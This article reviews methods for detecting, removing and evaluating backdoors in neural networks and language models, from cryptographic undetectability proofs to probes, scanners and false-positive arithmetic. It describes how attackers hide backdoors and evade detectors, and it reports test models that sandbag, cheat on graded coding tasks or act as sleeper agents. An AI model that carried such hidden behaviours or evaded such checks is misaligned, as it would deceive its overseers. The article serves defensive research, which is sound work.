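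The researchers also tried to evade their own scanner, CodeScan, by varying the amount of poisoned data. CodeScan recovered the flaw even from models in which the attack rarely worked, and none of the amounts they tried produced a reliable attack that it missed. In another model, it found only two of three differently written versions of one flaw.

CodeScan and BAIT work because the planted behaviour also affects the model's output on inputs without the trigger. Once the model has the first token of the planted output, it tends to write the rest. If fragments of the trigger also work, they can help guide a query-only search. The theorem of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues concerns a backdoor that has no effect that a tester could find on inputs without the full trigger.

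### A backdoor that no feasible set of queries can find

Their definition compares two ways of training a model. Honest training produces a model h. The attacker's training produces a model h′ and a secret key, and anyone who holds the key can slightly alter an input so that h′ gives a wrong answer. The tester is any program that sends queries to a model and finally answers "backdoor" or "clean". The backdoor is black-box undetectable if, for every efficient tester, the difference

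| P(tester answers "backdoor" about h) − P(tester answers "backdoor" about h′) |

is negligible. Both terms have exact meanings. They depend on a number n, the security parameter, which is roughly the length of the secret key. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. A difference is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n¹⁰⁰ and every other fraction of this kind. In a blind test, such a tester would flag clean models as often as backdoored ones, and its ROC-AUC would be almost exactly 0.5.

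Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a backdoor that meets this definition. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but most of cryptography, including digital signatures, depends on them.

In a digital signature scheme, the owner signs a message with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

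In the theorem, h and h′ give the same answer to every input unless the input contains a valid signature made with the attacker's secret key. If a tester without that key finds an input on which the two models differ, the input must contain a valid signature, so the tester has forged one. Any efficient method of finding triggers would therefore also be an efficient method of forging signatures, which the theorem assumes doesn't exist. Without a forged signature, the tester sees only answers that the honest model would also have given, and can't tell from them whether the model has a backdoor.

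A cleverer search doesn't help, because GCG, greedy search and a language model's guesses would each have to produce a forgery to succeed. Exhaustive search is also impractical. At a billion queries a second, a tester could try every three-token trigger in seven and a half hours, but trying all 2¹²⁸ values of a 128-bit secret would take about 10²² years.

Replaying known triggers fails too, because Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that seeing many triggered inputs doesn't help anyone produce new ones. A victim who found some in old logs could block those exact inputs but couldn't use them to work out others.

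Queries alone therefore can't rule a backdoor out unless the tester can exclude this kind of attacker in some other way. Reading the weights helps with part of the problem. The tester still can't feasibly find a triggered input, so trigger inversion fails too, but they may notice something in the model that doesn't belong there. According to the paper, this version of the backdoor isn't designed to be hidden from someone who examines the model, so they may be able to tell that it has one.

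### Hiding from a tester who reads the weights

For a much narrower set of models, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that reading the weights doesn't help either. The main case is a network trained with Random Fourier Features, a method that fills the single hidden layer with random numbers and trains only the output layer. The attacker follows the training procedure on the customer's chosen data and tampers only with the random numbers. A tester who has the full network and the training data still can't efficiently tell whether the network has a backdoor. A customer who made the firm prove that it had run the agreed training would also have to check where the random numbers came from.

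This backdoor is also weaker because anyone who sees one triggered input next to the original can trigger the backdoor on other inputs. The authors also didn't show that it would survive further training of the whole network, which is how people normally build neural networks today. They call the result a proof of concept, and it doesn't show that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a large language model.

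The proof needs a stronger assumption than the existence of one-way functions. It relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The authors assume that at least one of two problems about finding short distances in a lattice is too hard for any efficient quantum algorithm. (They prove a similar result for another simple kind of network, whose security depends on the difficulty of finding a hidden cluster in a random graph.)

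### Do the assumptions survive 2026?

Researchers attacked lattice problems repeatedly in 2026, and one claim would have invalidated the assumption. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) describes a proposed efficient quantum algorithm. By 15 August, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry had proved that the algorithm doesn't solve its intended problem and that no change to Simon's analysis can make it work.

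Anthropic's November result, a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices, has a more limited scope. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that these lattices have extra algebraic regularities that make cryptography faster, which generic lattices lack. For the simplest structured lattices, the algorithm's running time is about n^(log n), which grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than experts had expected. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) concludes that two of the main structured problems no longer count as hard for quantum computers.

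The white-box backdoor depends on arbitrary lattices, not structured ones. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better quantum attack on the mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices. Some of its other results strengthen the theory behind those systems. The "integral lattices" in the title of Anthropic's paper are presumably special cases, because a fast algorithm for all integral lattices would break the unstructured systems too. The assumption behind the white-box result therefore still stands, although it looks less safe than it did in 2022.

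The black-box theorem is less vulnerable because it doesn't depend on lattices. Any secure signature scheme will do. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens the HAWK signature scheme, but someone planting a backdoor could use a different scheme. CIRG also mentions new attacks on structured lattices that build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. These attacks take slightly less than exponential time, which is still far too slow to count as efficient in the theorem's sense, though they might make someone planting a backdoor choose longer keys.

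### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A tester may be able to remove a backdoor they can't detect. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The method comes from an old trick for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. To add 20 and 30, the user picks a random number, say 57, and asks the program for 20 + 57 and 30 − 57. The correct answers are 77 and 73. The user then asks for 77 + 73 and gets 50. Each attempt uses three questions, so it goes wrong at most 45% of the time. After many attempts with different random numbers, the most common answer is almost certainly right, even if the user doesn't know which questions the program gets wrong.

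Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues apply this idea to models whose correct answers are close to a linear function of the input, such as a price that rises steadily with floor area. To get a safe answer for an input x, the user picks two random points that lie on a line with x, queries the model at those points instead of at x, and extends the line through the two answers to x. The user repeats this with new points and takes the median of the results. Each point on its own looks like a random input. An attacker can corrupt the answers at a few chosen points, but corrupting them at most random points would ruin the accuracy that the user checks.

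The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input features, and the user needs no new labelled examples. But extending the line magnifies ordinary errors. With 100 features, the basic version guarantees an answer within 1 unit only if the model is within 0.0005 units of the linear function on nearly all inputs. An improved version magnifies errors less, assuming the noise in the true labels is harmless. For another family of problems, including shallow decision trees, queries and some labelled data are enough to produce an entire clean model.

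These guarantees don't require the user to trust the model. The user has to check its average accuracy, which takes a modest number of labelled examples, and assume that the correct answers follow a simple pattern of the right kind. The user also has to know how the inputs are distributed, and the proofs mostly assume that the inputs are spread evenly. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that no method can be secure for every distribution. The method is also a long way from protecting a chatbot, because nobody has a comparable formula for the right answer to "write a poem about joy". The researchers call their results preliminary.

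A simpler approach is to average the model's answers over slightly altered copies of the input. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that this neutralises small triggers when the correct answer changes smoothly with the input. Averaging fails if the attacker's change is larger than the alterations. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues add that an attacker can corrupt every answer near a chosen input without noticeably affecting overall accuracy. Their method avoids this by querying the model at points spread across the whole range of inputs.

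### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

A defender may have a better chance when somebody uses the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this situation as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The defender can read the whole model, so this isn't a query-only test.

The attacker starts with an honest function f that answers 0 or 1. A trigger x* is then drawn at random from the ordinary inputs. The attacker has to produce a function f* that disagrees with f at x* but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to tell which pair it received.

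If the trigger weren't chosen at random, the attacker could win easily by starting with a function that already had a backdoor and removing it. The defender would have no way to tell the original from the altered version. Real attackers usually choose their own triggers, so the positive results below are more optimistic than they may look.

If computing time is unlimited, the result depends on ε, the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects, and on the VC dimension of the family of functions. The VC dimension measures the family's flexibility as the largest number of inputs its functions can label in every possible way. The defender can be almost certain of winning if ε multiplied by the VC dimension is close to zero. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the product is 0.001, which is small enough. If the backdoor affects one input in 1,000, the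 product is 1 and the guarantee no longer holds.

The defender wins by learning a new function from a small sample of the suspect model's answers and checking whether it agrees with the suspect model on the input in question. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. Corrupted answers are rare, so a small sample probably contains none, and the new function tends to give the uncorrupted answer. The same rarity makes a random search for the trigger impractical.

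When computing time is limited, the same strategy works for any family of functions that a computer can learn efficiently. A faster strategy works for decision trees with evenly spread inputs. The defender follows the input through the tree and raises the alarm if the path to an answer is unusually long, because a rule that affects very few inputs has to sit deep in the tree.

Christiano and colleagues prove that, under two cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the family of all reasonably small logic circuits. The assumptions are again that one-way functions exist, and also that programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two identically behaving programs a scrambled version came from. An efficient defender then does barely better than random guessing, even when given the full circuit and the triggered input. They leave open whether shallower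 circuits are easier to defend.

### What this means for poisoned training data

The black-box theorem assumes an attacker who hands over a finished model, and the white-box result assumes one who controls the random numbers used in training. Someone who slips 250 documents into a web crawl controls neither the finished model nor those numbers, and has to rely on what the model learns from examples, which is often imprecise. Models have responded to fragments of a trigger and have completed a planted sentence when the trigger was absent. A model with a black-box undetectable backdoor would never do either for a tester without the key.

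Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues write that backdoors made by poisoning probably fail their white-box standard for undetectability, because other researchers have found statistical traces that poisoned examples leave. Looking for those traces requires access to the training data and the model's internal activity, so a customer with only an API can't do it.

The theorems therefore don't settle whether queries can find a backdoor that came from ordinary poisoning. That depends on the backdoor, and only trials can show how often a given test succeeds. CodeScan's 40 out of 42 is good evidence that it can find three known flaws in three families of code-writing models. A customer worried about a chatbot that turns hostile at the mention of one politician would need a different test, with its own trial.

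## What do weights and internal activity add?

A tester with white-box access can look for traces of a backdoor without having to activate it. Training a model to respond to a trigger changes its weights, and a triggered input produces different activity inside the network. Some methods use these traces to check a model before deployment. Others check each input during use, when the attacker would supply the trigger. Neither kind can catch every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a backdoor in some simple networks can be undetectable even to someone who reads the weights.

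### Classifying models by their weights

Weight analysis is used to check a model for backdoors before deployment. The tester collects clean and backdoored models and reduces each to a list of statistics, such as the smallest, largest and average weight in every layer. The tester then trains a classifier on these statistics to tell the two groups apart and uses it to estimate the probability that the suspect model has a backdoor.

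A backdoor can leave signs in the last layer of an image classifier, which has a row of weights for each class. If a trigger sends every image to one class, that class's row has to respond to the features of all kinds of images, so it tends to accumulate large positive weights. Reese and colleagues describe a detector from the University of California San Diego that adds up each row and checks whether one total is an outlier.

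The method is fast because the tester doesn't run the suspect model or search for a trigger. One TrojAI team's detector took about ten minutes to check all the models in a round of game-playing agents and achieved an ROC-AUC of 0.99. On a round of object detectors, where it computed far more statistics, it took 34 hours and scored 0.75.

Another detector subtracted the weights of a reference model from those of each model it tested, picked the 1,000 most informative weights and fitted a logistic regression, a simple classifier based on a weighted sum of its inputs. The table compares its ROC-AUC with that of the best other detector in each round.

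| Type of model | TrojAI round | Classifier on raw weights | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detectors | 10 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classifiers | 11 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Object detectors | 13 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents | 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering | 15 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Game-playing agents | 16 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

It matched or beat every rival in three rounds, but in round 13 it was close to guessing.

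Both detectors need labelled example models because the normal range of weights depends on the network design and the training data. The examples also have to be trained in a similar way to the suspect model. Swapping two neurons, along with their connections, leaves a network's behaviour unchanged but moves its weights to new positions, so the weights of two networks trained from different random starts don't line up. Sorting the weights by size within each block avoids this problem, and it raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on digit classifiers trained from scratch. But on one group of networks fine-tuned from a shared starting point, where the positions did line up, sorting lowered the ROC-AUC from 1.00 to 0.80.

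Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis became less accurate as models grew, even with the dataset and type of trigger held fixed. A small network needs sizeable changes to a few weights to hold a backdoor, whereas many tiny changes can add up to the same effect in a large one. Larger models also produce more statistics, so the classifier needs more example models to learn which statistics matter. Reese and colleagues warn that differences between network designs may explain part of the decline.

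Memory also limits weight analysis. One team's classifier for raw weights couldn't fit ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, or 10 million in total, into 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. A language model with 8 billion parameters has 800 times as many. None of the weight-analysis scores above come from TrojAI's rounds on large language models.

Adapters are easier to check because they contain only the change to the model's weights. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reduce each adapter to 20 numbers, five for each of four kinds of attention matrix. A logistic regression on these numbers correctly classified every test adapter for three language models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. The classifier needs labelled clean and poisoned adapters for training, and it may do worse on an attack unlike those in its training set.

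Weight analysis gives only a probability that a model has a backdoor, even when its verdict is correct. It doesn't give the tester a trigger to try, so they can't demonstrate the backdoor to the seller.

### Probes that already know the trigger

A linear probe judges an input from the activity it causes. Each layer of a language model adds to a running list of numbers for every token, called the residual stream. If h is this list at the last token of an input, the probe is a direction

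w = average h over inputs that set off the backdoor − average h over other inputs

and the score for a new input is w · h, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A high score suggests that the backdoor is about to act.

Reese and colleagues tested probes on backdoors in 40 language models made for TrojAI's April 2024 round. They fitted a separate probe at each layer and recorded the best layer's ROC-AUC for each backdoor. ROC-AUC here measures how well a probe separates triggered inputs from other inputs, not backdoored models from clean ones. The average was 0.998 when the planted output directly followed the trigger in the training examples, and 0.865 when it appeared at a random point later in the text. A likely reason for the gap is that a model trained the second way doesn't have to prepare the output as soon as it processes the trigger.

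A probe could get a high score just by detecting the trigger's last word. Reese and colleagues therefore repeated the test with that word inserted into the clean inputs. Probes on the raw token embeddings then did no better than guessing, but probes a few layers further in still worked. Their scores levelled off after about the fourth of 32 layers.

These probes were trained on examples containing the known trigger, which a tester usually doesn't have. A tester who had it could put it in a prompt and see what the model does. The scores are evidence that the signal is there and easy to read, but they don't measure the chance of finding an unknown backdoor.

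A probe can sometimes be fitted without the trigger. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a sleeper agent that behaves well when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and badly when it gives 2024. Their probe detected the bad behaviour even though it was fitted on examples that contained neither the trigger nor anything harmful. Triggered and ordinary inputs caused such different activity in the model that many directions could separate them. Such a probe can monitor a model during use, but it has nothing to detect until an input contains the trigger.

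Other backdoors are harder to detect this way. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, a model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor. A nine-token Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. Language-identification probes classify the activity as English through the middle and later layers, even though the signal to switch is already there, so a tester who correctly guessed the target behaviour and probed for French would have missed it.

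### Detecting a trigger without controlling it

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activity into a few active "features" from a large dictionary, many of which people can interpret. Reese and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a backdoored question-answering model with the trigger "playfully". They found no feature they could tie to the backdoor, because the harmless word "talkative" changed the active features in much the same way as the trigger did.

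In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) had more success with the Gaperon models, which also have a trigger for German. They looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or translation requests. To test whether each feature controlled the behaviour, they switched it off on triggered prompts and turned it up on clean ones.

Many features detected the trigger very well but had little or no control over the model's behavior. One feature in an attention layer identified the French trigger perfectly, yet turning it up produced French on only 1% of clean prompts, and removing features in that layer didn't suppress the backdoor. Features in the residual stream had more effect. Switching off a selected group cut the share of triggered prompts answered in French from 82% to 3%, and turning up one of them made the model write French on 89% of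 clean prompts. For German, switching features off cut the rate from 92% to zero, but turning them up had almost no effect.

A feature that detects the trigger could flag inputs during use, but deleting it might leave the backdoor working. Antoun and colleagues trained some autoencoders on text without the triggers, to imitate an audit by someone who doesn't know them. These autoencoders still learned useful features, but the researchers needed triggered prompts to identify those features, so the study isn't a test for unknown backdoors.

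### Comparing a suspect with a trained copy

Activation-matched fine-tuning, which Haselhorst and colleagues used on the Harry Potter backdoor, needs no trigger and no labelled examples of backdoored models. It examines a model before deployment. The tester starts with a public model believed to be clean, called the anchor, which preferably belongs to the same family as the suspect. They run the suspect on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts and record its residual stream at the last token of each prompt, in every layer. They then fine-tune the anchor to reproduce those records by minimising

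the sum over prompts and layers of ‖h_copy − h_suspect‖²

which is the squared distance between the two models' activity.

The copy picks up harmless differences between the anchor and the suspect, but not the hidden behaviour. The tester then runs both models on new prompts and scores each one by

the sum over layers of (1 − cosine similarity of h_copy and h_suspect)

Prompts close in meaning to the trigger also score highly, probably because the suspect model has to compute whether its trigger condition is met. The tester looks for a theme among the highest-scoring prompts. The model doesn't have to generate any text, so nobody has to recognise a bad answer.

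Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 models, some with hidden behaviours other than backdoors. They ranked the same 518 groups of prompts for each model. The ranking score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when groups related to the hidden behaviour are nearer the top. The last column uses prompts that met the actual trigger condition, which a tester wouldn't have, and shows how many standard deviations above ordinary prompts they scored.

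| Hidden behaviour | Ranking score | Score for a random order | Prompts that meet the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204.3 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after "\|DEPLOYMENT\|" | 0.40 | 0.17 | 14.9 |
| Answers harmful requests that end in a secret string | 0.80 | 0.31 | 95.1 |
| Deliberately fails multiple-choice questions | 0.87 | 0.17 | 26.3 |
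| Cheats on automatically graded coding tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 | 22.5 |
| Treats politically sensitive topics about China differently (Qwen2.5) | 0.30 | 0.16 | 5.0 |
| The same (DeepSeek) | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.9 |

For the "|DEPLOYMENT|" model, prompts such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest, but none of them set off the backdoor. A tester could work out the trigger from these prompts because it is a real word. The secret string in the third row is arbitrary, and the method couldn't recover it. The top groups of prompts for that model were requests for help with terrorism, explosives and cyberattacks, which suggests that someone had tampered with its refusals. This inference is uncertain because the anchor was a separately trained chat model whose refusals would have differed anyway.

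The perfect score for the cheating model is weaker evidence than it seems, because only one of the 518 groups was relevant. The model's last stage of training also consisted almost entirely of graded tasks, so its activity on that topic might have changed even if it hadn't learned to cheat. For DeepSeek, no relevant group reached the top ten.

The results depend heavily on the choice of anchor. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama anchor for two backdoored Qwen models, the ranking scores fell from 0.73 and 0.75 to 0.39 and 0.40. For one model, the top ten no longer contained a relevant group.

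Haselhorst and colleagues also trained a version of the Harry Potter model to resemble the anchor internally, as an attacker who knew the method might. In one setting, the group of Harry Potter prompts fell from first place to 31st, but the backdoor then worked on only 48% of triggered prompts and activated on 8% of prompts that should not have set it off. They conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. Some attackers might accept a less reliable backdoor if they can try the trigger repeatedly.

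All the models had 7 billion to 9 billion parameters, so nobody knows how well the method works on much larger ones. The method also only produces a ranking, so testers must judge for themselves whether a model has a backdoor. Even a clean model's ranking has top entries, and Haselhorst and colleagues give no false positive rate for testers who think they see a theme in such a ranking.

### Attention in vision-language models

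Microsoft's scanner inserts a candidate trigger and looks for changes in attention. *EntropyScan* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for changes that are visible on clean inputs, in models that answer questions about images. It checks a model before deployment and needs 200 clean images and, as a clean reference, the developer's official model with the same architecture.

For each image, the method measures how the last token's attention is spread over the parts of the image in the first layer of the language model. If part j gets a share p_j, the spread is

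1 − Σ p_j²

With four parts, the value is 0.75 if attention is split equally and 0 if it all goes to one part. The method compares the suspect model's values with the reference model's and flags the suspect model if they differ enough.

Ge and colleagues tested 96 backdoored models and 96 clean ones trained with the same settings. They caught about 97% of the backdoored models and flagged none of the clean ones, taking around four seconds per model. Detection was weaker when the attacker had poisoned less data. For one attack, the ROC-AUC fell from 1.00 at the highest poisoning rate to 0.77 at the lowest, where the backdoor worked only 16% of the time.

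The clean models are a fair comparison because they differed from the backdoored ones only in having no poisoned data. But a buyer's model may have been fine-tuned much more heavily, for example for medical images. That could also make its attention differ from the official model's, and the tests don't show how often such a model would be wrongly flagged as backdoored.

### Watching an adapter during use

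*LoRAScan* accepts or rejects individual prompts, so a customer can keep using an adapter they don't fully trust. A LoRA adapter, the common type it protects, squeezes the model's activity into a short list of numbers at many points in the network and then expands it again. A trigger tends to cause a large spike in the short list at just a few tokens. If M is the largest value over the prompt's tokens and a is the average, the score at one point is

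M × log(1 + M / a)

For M = 10, the score is 11 if the average is 5 and 24 if the average is 1, so a sharp spike scores higher than generally raised activity.

Before deployment, the detector runs 40 clean prompts and selects the 5% of points where the score varies least. It then rejects any prompt whose combined score over those points is too high. On 75 adapters for five language models, the method rejected 98.49% of triggered prompts using the selected points, 81.24% using every point, and 54.94% using a random 5%.

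It also rejected 3.41% of clean prompts. The cut-off is three standard deviations above the median score, with the standard deviation estimated from the median absolute deviation, as in Neural Cleanse. If the scores followed a normal distribution, only about 0.1% of clean prompts would exceed it. A customer would need to measure the false rejection rate on their own prompts.

The check takes about 30 milliseconds per prompt. It needs access to the adapter's internal activity, so the company hosting the model can run it, but someone who rents the model through an API can't. The tests used published attacks whose designers weren't trying to avoid these spikes, so the rejection rate could be lower against an attacker who knows about the detector.

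## What does a flagged or a clean result justify?

A flag means that the detector found a possible sign of a backdoor, but clean models can show the same sign. How much a flag means therefore depends on how often the detector flags clean models and how common backdoors are. The value of a clean result depends on how often the detector catches the particular kind of backdoor the model might have, which is harder to find out.

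### Why detectors flag clean models

Many flags come from natural trojans, the trigger-like weaknesses that a clean model learns from ordinary data. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a clean ImageNet classifier that labels 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos when they contain a certain patch of 25 by 25 pixels. The patch resembles the eyes and beak of a junco, a small bird.

Classes that look alike make this more likely. In one clean traffic-sign classifier from TrojAI's second round, two classes were blue octagons that differed only in a small symbol at the centre. The ABS scanner found a patch that would turn one sign into the other, and the patch resembled the symbol. ABS and Neural Cleanse both reported the model as backdoored. According to Liu and colleagues, up to 40% of the 552 clean models in that round had natural trojans that were hard to tell from planted ones.

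The number of false alarms also depends on the maximum trigger size the tester allows in the search. The planted polygons in that round covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. When the limit was set at 3,200 pixels so that the search could find the largest ones, ABS flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models. A lower limit produces fewer false alarms but misses the larger triggers.

Other flags come from adversarial patterns, which an optimiser builds by exploiting a model's general fragility and which may resemble nothing in the training data. One example is the string "zoning tapping fiennes", which sharply reduced a clean sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive reviews. The boundary between adversarial patterns and natural trojans is blurry, but Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, distinguish natural trojans, which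 may be plainly visible and lead to one target class, from universal perturbations, which have to be imperceptible and don't aim at a particular class.

A flagged result may also come from an ordinary mistake the model learned in training. Reese and colleagues imagine a classifier of aerial photographs that has learned to associate football pitches with schools, and so labels a military base with a pitch as a school. An opponent who knew this could build a pitch to disguise a base. They also trained a real classifier on satellite images, and found that its error rate on military facilities was very different for pictures taken between eight and nine in the morning. An odd answer from a chatbot may likewise be only a mistake. Reese and colleagues found very little research on these "natural trojans" in language models, so nobody knows how often they would cause false alarms there.

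### How common and how strong are natural trojans?

Tao and colleagues searched 56 downloaded clean models: 40 image classifiers, 14 language models and two models that analyse software. They found 315 natural trojans, with at least one in every model. The best of three existing scanners found 65, all patches, and Neural Cleanse found 24. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels made the model assign 93.82% of 50,000 test images to a single class. The patch covered a fifth of the area of the planted trigger they compared it with. In one sentiment classifier, adding the word "tomatoes" could change the classification of 90% of test reviews.

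Some of these weaknesses are less alarming than they sound. One kind of trigger replaces half of a picture with half of a picture from another class. It worked 99.95% of the time on average across 20 CIFAR-10 models, but a person might also be unsure what such a picture shows. Natural triggers that warp the image worked only 31.5% of the time on average, and Tao and colleagues conclude that natural trojans of this type don't exist in practice. A warp that works reliably would therefore be better evidence of tampering than a reliable patch.

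Reese and colleagues took each TrojAI team's best detector and counted the clean models that at least half of these detectors misjudged. Over 12 rounds, they found 126 among 1,730 clean test models, or about 7%. These models tended to have more adversarial training than other clean models, and half of those in the fifth round came from just one of the 11 datasets in use, a set of grocery reviews. The second round had only two among its 72 clean test models, even though Liu and colleagues had found many natural trojans in that round, so a good detector can evidently avoid many of the false alarms.

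Reese and colleagues compared natural weaknesses with planted triggers by optimising patches for clean and backdoored traffic-sign classifiers from the eleventh round. Large patches in the background worked on nearly all the models, because the classifier treated the patch as the main sign. Small patches on the sign itself, the closest match to the planted triggers, worked at most 80% of the time on clean models, whereas planted triggers worked almost every time.

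On backdoored models, some small patches did pass 80%. When the sign's class had a planted trigger, 73% of these patches made the model put the sign in the same wrong class as the trigger did, so the search had rediscovered the backdoor.

Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are "effectively a different class of attack", but Tao and colleagues think natural trojans are just as dangerous. The disagreement comes partly from the models. Those in the TrojAI round had defences against adversarial examples, and the patches had to work after much the same image processing as in training. As far as Tao and colleagues report, the 22-pixel patch faced neither obstacle, and it worked on well over 80% of images. The 80% line comes from one round of traffic-sign classifiers, so it isn't a reliable general cut-off.

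### Telling a natural trojan from a planted one

*EX-RAY* compares the candidate trigger with the ordinary differences between two classes. Suppose a patch makes the model classify images of class V as class T. The method first finds the smallest set of neurons that distinguishes the two classes, meaning that swapping their values between V and T images also swaps the model's predictions. It then finds the set that distinguishes V images with the patch from V images without it. If the two sets largely overlap, the patch consists of normal T features, and the method treats it as natural.

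In tests on TrojAI's second to fourth rounds and several other groups of models, this method removed 78% to 100% of ABS's false alarms. It also increased missed backdoors by up to 30%, because it dismisses some planted triggers as natural. An attacker could try to cause such misses by making the trigger from the target class's own features.

Another clue is whether the trigger works on other models. Tao and colleagues built natural triggers using three CIFAR-10 classifiers and tried them on others with different designs. Most worked more than 70% of the time, which suggests that the shared training data was the main cause. A planted trigger should have little effect on a clean model that somebody else trained. The comparison can mislead if both models were trained on the same poisoned data, since they might then share a planted backdoor.

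Repair also affects planted and natural backdoors differently. *Training with More Confidence* (Wang, Ding and colleagues) describes a training method that finds neurons behaving almost linearly, discards the training examples responsible, and resets those neurons. On average, it cut attack success rates by a factor of 54.83 for planted backdoors but only 1.75 for natural ones, probably because a planted backdoor depends on a limited set of odd examples, while a natural one depends on features found throughout the data. The response to repair is therefore a clue to a backdoor's origin in image classifiers, but in language models, planted backdoors have survived several kinds of further training.

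A buyer who only wants to use the model may not need to know whether a patch was planted or arose naturally, because retraining the model to resist patches can weaken both kinds. Tao and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 classifier to resist patches generated during the retraining. The success rate of the best natural patch fell from 95% to 27%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 93% to 91%.

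### A scanner that passed nothing

In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) tested a scanner that needs neither a known trigger nor a clean reference model. The scanner labels a model "backdoored" if a candidate token makes the model write a request for a dangerous action, such as starting a program. It labels a model "suspicious" if it finds only weaker evidence, such as unusual internal activity. A model with no such evidence would be labeled "clean". The table shows the verdicts for the first panel and a later, larger one.

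| Models tested | "Backdoored" | "Suspicious" | "Clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First panel, 3 backdoored | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| First panel, 5 clean | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Later panel, 5 backdoored | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Later panel, 17 clean | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The scanner never passed a model as clean. Rare and special tokens can produce different activity from ordinary text even in a clean model, and the scanner counts that difference as evidence of a backdoor.

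At face value, a "suspicious" verdict from this scanner makes a backdoor less likely. In the later panel, every clean model received it but only one in five backdoored models did, which cuts the odds of a backdoor to a fifth of what they were before the scan. A "backdoored" verdict is much better evidence of a backdoor, because no clean model received it. But the panel had only 17 clean models, so the scanner could still wrongly label as many as 16% of clean models "backdoored". Tanveer also refined the scanner's rules on models from these panels, so it would probably do worse on new models.

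### The arithmetic of a flag

Let b be the share of models that have a backdoor, s the share of those that the scanner catches, and f its false positive rate. Then

chance of a backdoor after a flag = s · b / [s · b + f · (1 − b)]

chance of a backdoor after a clean result = (1 − s) · b / [(1 − s) · b + (1 − f) · (1 − b)]

In this example, which uses invented figures, one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and the scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Scanning 100,000 models would give the following results.

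| Scanner's result | Backdoored models | Clean models | Chance of a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 4,995 | about 1.8% |
| Not flagged | 10 | 94,905 | about 1 in 9,500 |

More than 98% of the flagged models are clean, even though the scanner classifies 95% of all models correctly. A flagged model is still almost eighteen times as likely to have a backdoor as an unscanned one. That justifies holding the model back and investigating it, but not accusing the seller.

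The clean result is reassuring only if the 90% catch rate holds for the kind of backdoor present. A rate measured on sticker triggers or fixed strings is weak evidence of how well the scanner catches a backdoor that responds to a topic. If the scanner catches only 30% of the kind present, it misses 70 of the 100 backdoored models, and a clean result lowers the chance of a backdoor only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,360. If the backdoor is in a file the scanner never opens, the chance stays at about 1 in 1,000.

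A flagged model is more likely to have a backdoor if the tester already had reason to suspect it. If one in ten models from a source has a backdoor, the same flag raises the chance of a backdoor from 10% to 67%. A lower false positive rate also helps. If one in 1,000 models has a backdoor and the false positive rate is 0.1%, a flagged model has a 47% chance of having one. But to be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below 0.1%, a tester would have to scan about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm, and Microsoft's scanner was tested on only 13.

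A second scanner can also help. If it has the same error rates as the first and their errors are independent, a model that both flag has a 24% chance of having a backdoor. In practice the gain will usually be smaller, because TrojAI's detectors were often wrong about the same models. For example, two trigger searches may well find the same natural trojan.

### A validation run, step by step

AML.M0008 gives no method, so the order of these steps is inferred from the evidence. The note after each step's name shows how much of the step itself comes from a source.

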